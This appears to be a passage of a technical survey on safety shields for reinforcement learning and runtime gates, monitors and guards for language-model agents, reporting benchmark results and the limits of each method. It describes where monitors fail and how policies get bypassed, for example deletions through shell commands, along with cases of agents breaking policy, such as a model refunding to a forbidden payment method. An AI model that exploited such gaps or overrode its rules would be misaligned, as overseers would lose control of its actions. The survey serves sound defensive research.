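Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, handle larger models by dividing them into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and computing a smaller shield for each. If the agent could be in either of two quarters, it may take only actions that both shields allow. These are some of their computation times, with a limit of 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours):

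| Task | States in full model | One shield | Several smaller shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with traps | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Maze with traps | 401 | timed out | 1,605 s |
| Intercepting a robot | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 450 s |
| Intercepting a robot | 49,235 | timed out | 4,601 s |

The maze is hard for its size because the agent observes only whether it is on a trap, at the exit or neither, so most cells look the same. The largest model with a stated size has about five times as many states as the largest that a single shield could handle, although the paper's abstract gives the increase as two orders of magnitude. Agents with the smaller shields never broke the rule either. They succeeded in 75% of training runs, compared with 90% for a single shield, and both reached 95% after training. The engineers still had to choose the division by hand.

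### Errors in perception

A shield that depends on the exact state loses its guarantee when the agent misreads that state. On the dry loading platform, coasting at speed 3 is safe with six free cells ahead but not with five. If the robot's camera reports six cells when there are five, the shield allows coasting, and the robot can no longer stop before the edge. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) gives the example of a car that misreads its lane in fog. The paper looks for a correction that changes the original controller's behaviour as little as possible, which rules out the trivial solution of always braking.

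An image classifier may occasionally confuse almost any two states, so the camera's report may rule out almost none of them. A shield that again considered every state consistent with the report would then block nearly every action. Scarbro and colleagues use conformal prediction to get a smaller set of states, which contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Their shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. In a case study of an aircraft that follows a taxiway by camera, this shield could lower the probability of reaching an unsafe state compared with one that assumes perfect perception.

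The 95% is the probability that the set for a single image contains the true state. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one miss in 20 images would be 64%, although not every miss causes an accident. The 95% is also an average over all images, so if the test data contained little fog, the sets could miss the true state in most foggy images.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* instead keeps track of how likely each state is, using a range for each of the classifier's error rates. The numbers in its two-state example also fit the robot between the doors. Before looking, the robot gives state A a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The classifier reports "A" between 70% and 90% of the time in state A, and between 20% and 40% of the time in state B. After such a report, the lowest possible probability of state A is

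(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

and the highest is 0.87. If the shield requires a probability of at least 0.6 that an action is safe, it blocks the left door. A shield that used the middle of each range would calculate 0.73 and allow it. For a fatal mistake, engineers would of course set the requirement much closer to 1.

The method and its variants improved safety over existing shields in four case studies. However, the version with a proof was too slow for the largest models, and a faster version based on sampling lacks the proof.

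### Estimating risk from imagined trajectories

Engineers can rarely write down a transition model for camera images, but an agent can learn one, called a world model. This neural network compresses each image into a short list of numbers and predicts how the list changes after each action. It can also learn to predict whether a state breaks the safety rule.

To check an action, the shield starts from the current image, applies the action in the world model, and simulates perhaps 15 more steps under a cautious backup policy. It repeats this many times with different random outcomes. If 5 of 500 simulated trajectories contain a violation, the shield estimates the risk at 1% and compares this with its limit.

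More trajectories reduce the sampling error but not the model's own errors, which accumulate from step to step. If each predicted step has a 1% chance of going differently from reality, the chance of at least one such error in 15 steps is

1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 14%.

An action with an estimated risk of 1% could therefore have a true risk of about 15%.

An error in recognising the current state can be worse. If the network misses a pedestrian, all 500 trajectories start on an empty road, and the estimated risk stays at zero even if the shield simulates more of them. A guarantee would require a proven limit on all of these errors. Even for a small grid without images, the proof behind *RECREG* requires billions of trials per action.

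### Several agents

Two robots approach a crossing from different sides, and the crossing has room for only one of them:

| | Robot B waits | Robot B goes |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A waits | safe | safe |
| Robot A goes | safe | collision |

Each robot can go safely as long as the other waits. Suppose each robot has its own shield. If both shields are designed on the assumption that the other robot will wait, they let both robots go, and the robots collide. If both shields are designed to keep their robot safe whatever the other one does, both robots wait forever.

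A central shield receives both robots' proposed actions and blocks only the combination in which both go. But it needs a reliable connection to every robot and a model that covers all of them together. With 100 positions per robot, two robots have 10,000 joint positions and five have 10 billion. If each robot has five actions, the shield for five robots also has to check 3,125 joint actions in every state.

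Separate shields can stay small if engineers divide the responsibility in advance. For example, B's shield can make B wait whenever A is at the crossing. Engineers can then safely design A's shield on the assumption that B will wait. The drawback is that B waits even when A isn't going. Giving B priority instead would be just as safe.

Carr and colleagues (2025) mention two designs with separate shields. In the design by Melcer and colleagues, the agents don't need to communicate. Brorholt and colleagues use assume-guarantee reasoning, where one agent's shield may rely on what another's guarantees, as in the crossing example. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that most verification problems are undecidable when agents decide separately, so no algorithm can solve them in every case.

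A shield that controls only one agent can take less computation if it checks the other agents one at a time. Könighofer and colleagues explain that the six-hour shield covered a single opponent, and that the program combined the results for four opponents during play. Checking opponents separately can miss a trap that requires two of them. Suppose a robot is in a corridor and another robot approaches from each end. The first robot could escape either one alone by leaving through the opposite end, so it passes each separate check even though the two robots together block both exits.

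## Applying shields and reachability to language-model agents

A language-model agent writes text and uses software tools. The text grows one token at a time, and a token is a word or part of a word. When the text contains a tool call, such as `delete_database("orders")`, a surrounding program runs it and adds the result to the text. Engineers can describe such an agent as an MDP at two levels:

| | Writing text | Using tools |
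|---|---|---|
| State | The text so far | The text plus the files, accounts and databases outside it |
| Action | The next token | A complete tool call |
| Transition model | Adds the token to the text | Mostly unknown |
| Catastrophic state | Text that a judge rates as harmful | Real damage, such as lost data |

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) works at the first level and treats text generation up to a fixed length as a Markov chain. The transition probabilities are the model's next-token probabilities, so engineers can know them exactly, which is usually not possible. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10^500 different texts of 100 tokens, and which of them count as harmful depends on the judge.

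At the second level, the harm is often clearer, but the transition model is missing. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) defines failure by outcomes instead of words. In its example, a shopping assistant fails when the user's bank balance drops below the monthly cost of living, even if the assistant's messages look harmless.

The methods below all act while the agent is in use. None shields the language model's training, though several train a separate guard beforehand.

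### From a rule to a blocked tool call

Take the rule "never delete a database before a verified backup". In LTL it is

G ¬delete ∨ (¬delete U verified).

A specification can require that the agent either never deletes the database or doesn't delete it until a verification has succeeded. This is a safety property, even though its formula contains an "until", because every violation can be detected at the moment of deletion.

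It also has a gap. If the agent verifies a backup on Monday, adds orders on Tuesday and deletes the database on Wednesday, it loses Tuesday's orders without breaking the rule. A better automaton forgets the backup whenever the data change. Here "verified" means that a tool has compared the backup with the live database:

| Memory | Verification succeeds | Data change | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| No current backup | current backup | no current backup | broken |
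| Current backup | current backup | no current backup | no current backup |

Suppose a user asks the agent to free some disk space, and it proposes `delete_database("orders")`. The memory for that database is "no current backup", so the call would lead to "broken". The gate blocks the call and returns an error that identifies the missing step. After the agent creates and verifies a backup, the memory changes to "current backup", and the gate allows the next delete call.

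This rule needs no backward computation, because the agent can always refrain from deleting. Backward computation becomes necessary when inaction can break the rule. For example, if the agent must unlock an account within ten minutes of locking it, and the unlocking tool may fail, the state is dangerous as soon as the agent locks the account.

In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built Agent-C to enforce rules of this kind. It can check a call's arguments, the results of earlier calls and the current contents of a database. They prove that every call it lets through keeps the run within the rules. However, its solver only checks that *some* continuation would satisfy the rules, whereas a classical shield requires that the agent can satisfy them whatever the tools return. The proof also assumes that no other process changes the data, so if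 a colleague adds an order between the verification and the deletion, that order is lost.

The agent may also be able to delete the database with a shell command that removes its files. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a more recent gate, lists shell commands among the tools whose effects it cannot determine. A conservative abstraction would have to treat every shell command as a possible deletion.

### Explicit rules before tool calls

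The simplest alternative to a gate is to put the policy in the agent's prompt. Kamath and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose prompt required refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. A simulated customer insisted on PayPal, and the model tried to send the refund there. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) also found prompting unreliable. Their guard, trained on examples, cut the success rate of attacks by 40–44% compared with prompting, but it provides no guarantee.

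*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for writing rules that constrain a language-model agent's actions. Each rule has a trigger (for example, the agent is about to pour something), a check (such as whether the target is missing from a list of things that may get wet) and a response. The response can stop the agent, ask the user, run a preset action or tell the model to reconsider.

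In a simulated household, the agent without rules carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in a category. With rules it carried out none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The checks took about a millisecond, compared with nearly ten seconds for the agent's whole run. But the rules were written by hand from descriptions of the benchmark's own risks, so the result shows only that rules stop hazards identified in advance.

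In the coding tests, the agent tried to run 422 programs across 750 risky tasks, and the rules flagged 333 of them. The authors judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless. Most of the unflagged programs didn't contain the fault the task called for.

Rules written by a language model had larger gaps. OpenAI's o1 wrote household rules with a recall of 71%. One rule did not cover the danger of heating a kettle full of wine. Another banned all pouring, so the agent could no longer water a plant.

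*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) automates more of the process. GPT-4o extracts LTL rules from policy documents, and the system learns a weight for each rule from labelled examples. Before each action, models and other tools label the basic statements in the rules as true or false. The system then compares a weighted score for taking the action with one for not taking it. The weights can reduce the effect of badly extracted rules, but they also mean that an action can go ahead even if it violates a rule.

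On recorded web tasks, ShieldAgent classified 90–92% of runs correctly and raised false alarms on 4.8% of the safe ones. It took 31 to 34 seconds per run. When it gave live feedback to a web agent, the share of successful GitLab tasks that complied with the policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7%. Nearly half of those tasks still broke the policy, so despite its name the system doesn't provide a shield's guarantee.

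Agent-C enforces its rules as hard constraints. On simulated customer-service tasks, it raised compliance to 100%, from 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the policy also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) attributes such gains to the fact that a forbidden call can corrupt the database so badly that the agent can no longer finish the task, while blocking the call lets the agent try again.

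*NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into gates, also raised success on airline tasks. In a different benchmark, however, its gate lowered success on harmless tasks by up to 76 percentage points, because legitimate work there can have the same structure as an attack. If a real payment and a fraudulent one use the same call with the same kinds of arguments, a gate that checks only the call and the kinds of arguments must allow both or block both.

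How the gate refuses a call also matters for task success. *LEANGUARD*, whose policies are written in the proof language Lean, stopped every forbidden call in its customer-service tests. Without it, at least 33 such calls ran and changed data. Task success was 72.7% without the gate, 70.9% when the gate gave feedback and 68.9% when it refused without feedback. Only the drop to 68.9% was statistically significant.

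### Risk estimated from recorded runs

A rule that checks only the next call may act too late. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025; earlier called Pro2Guard) therefore estimates the probability of a future violation. In one example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

Engineers first choose a few yes-or-no statements, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of answers is a state. The program counts how often the agent moved from one state to another in recorded runs. In 31 of 184 moves from the state with the stove off and the agent in the kitchen, for example, the agent turned the stove on, which gives a probability of 17%. From these numbers the program calculates the chance that the run will stay safe. If it is below a threshold, the program either stops the agent or adds a warning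 to its prompt:

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warnings preserved far more of the agent's usefulness, but the model can ignore them. Each check took less than 50 milliseconds with the probabilities calculated in advance.

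The monitor was also tested on a driving system that isn't a language model. At a threshold of 0.7, it warned of violations up to 38.7 seconds ahead but raised a false alarm on every safe run. At 0.3, it raised no false alarms and warned 0.01 to 15.8 seconds ahead.

The method has a statistical guarantee, but the experiments don't meet its conditions. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the household models would need between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs, but the experiments used only 30 per task. The guarantee also assumes that the chosen statements capture everything relevant about the past.

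Even with unlimited data, ProbGuard's estimate would differ from the risk that a probabilistic shield uses. The shield calculates the lowest risk that any policy can achieve from a state, whereas ProbGuard calculates the risk if the agent keeps behaving as it did in the recordings. Engineers therefore need new recordings whenever they replace the language model.

Intervening can also change the agent's behaviour. Ray (2026) shows in *What Can Be Enforced?* that recorded runs may then not predict how the agent and the gate will perform together. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests its rules only on recordings and leaves the agent's adaptation to future work. Recordings can still reveal false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a replay in which generic rules flagged about 70% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs.

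### Reachability inside the model

A language model converts the text so far into long lists of numbers, called internal representations, before it chooses the next token. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, use one of these lists as the state. They assume that the model always picks the most likely token, so each text has only one continuation.

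A classifier trained on tweets provides the violation function, which is positive if the text is more likely than not to be offensive. A small network then learns a safety value with the discounted update used for robots. When this value indicates danger, the program tries small random changes to the list of numbers and keeps the one with the best value, without changing the language model's weights.

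For Llama 2, an older open model, the monitor caught 98.5% of the completions that became offensive but also flagged 25% of the others. If 14% of completions are offensive, as in one test set, about three in five alarms are false. Across five models, steering prevented 54% to 85% of offensive completions. Responses took 0.8 to 2.4 seconds on average, generally less than with two earlier steering methods.

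Steering sometimes degraded the text. One completion asked how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". The method was trained and scored with the same classifier, so a completion could count as a success only because the classifier mislabeled it. *GenCtrl* (2026), which uses sampling to estimate which outputs a controller can reach, also found that control over generative models is fragile.

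This safety value predicts where the text is heading without intervention, but doesn't establish whether steering could still help. Pandya and colleagues learn a value closer to the original definition. Their guard is a small language model that reads a description of the scene and learns in a simulator which action best avoids failure. It can then protect other language models without retraining them.

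In a driving simulation, the learned guard reached the goal safely in 77% of runs and failed in 19%. A guard with access to the exact positions failed in 13%, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning failed in 59%. The learned guard detected only 56% of the actions that led to failure, because it overestimated its ability to recover. In a shopping test, it kept the cart within budget in seven of eight cases, the same as GPT-4o.

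A guard that can recover is most useful where refusing to act is itself dangerous. An agent can safely decline to delete a database, but a car heading for an obstacle will hit it unless the guard steers it away. According to the paper, many agent tasks lack the reliable simulator needed to train such a guard.

### Which guarantees survive

Ray proves that a deterministic gate can still enforce a safety policy exactly if its memory can distinguish permitted beginnings of a run from forbidden ones and the facts it checks are correct. The backup rule meets these conditions if the verification tool is trustworthy, because the gate needs one bit of memory per database.

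"Never send a misleading email" doesn't qualify, because no tool can look up whether an email is misleading. A judge model has to estimate it. Engineers can calibrate the judge on test cases to limit its average error rate, but meeting a strict limit may require blocking everything. Ray also shows that calibration on harmless data doesn't carry over to inputs an attacker has altered, unless engineers add a safety margin.

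### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes giving AI systems a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines what must hold, and a verifier establishes that the system satisfies the specification in that model. A classical shield does this on a small scale, with the safety abstraction as the world model, the temporal-logic rule as the specification, and the backward computation as the verifier.

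The reason to build world models is that many safety requirements concern effects, and a rule about tool calls covers effects only if someone knows what the calls do. A world model needs only as much detail as the specification and the deployment setting require. Where possible, it should include too many outcomes rather than too few.

That caution is also a weakness, because a model that includes everything a shell command might do, or everything a person might do after reading a message, could leave the agent with almost no permitted actions, like the robot whose brakes might always fail. A more precise model is hard to trust. Yu (2026) argues in *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions don't establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions. The specification is also hard to write, since most kinds of harm have no agreed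 formula. All three problems are much less serious for an agent that only changes airline bookings than for a general assistant.

Progress since 2024 fits that pattern. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still describes learned, verifiable world models as a vision, though it points to early results on some components, such as models whose simplification error engineers can measure. The gates in *LEANGUARD* and *NOMOS* combine formal policies with automatic checking, but they cover only tool calls, not the wider world. The guard built by Pandya and colleagues learns from consequences in a simulator, but it has no verifier.
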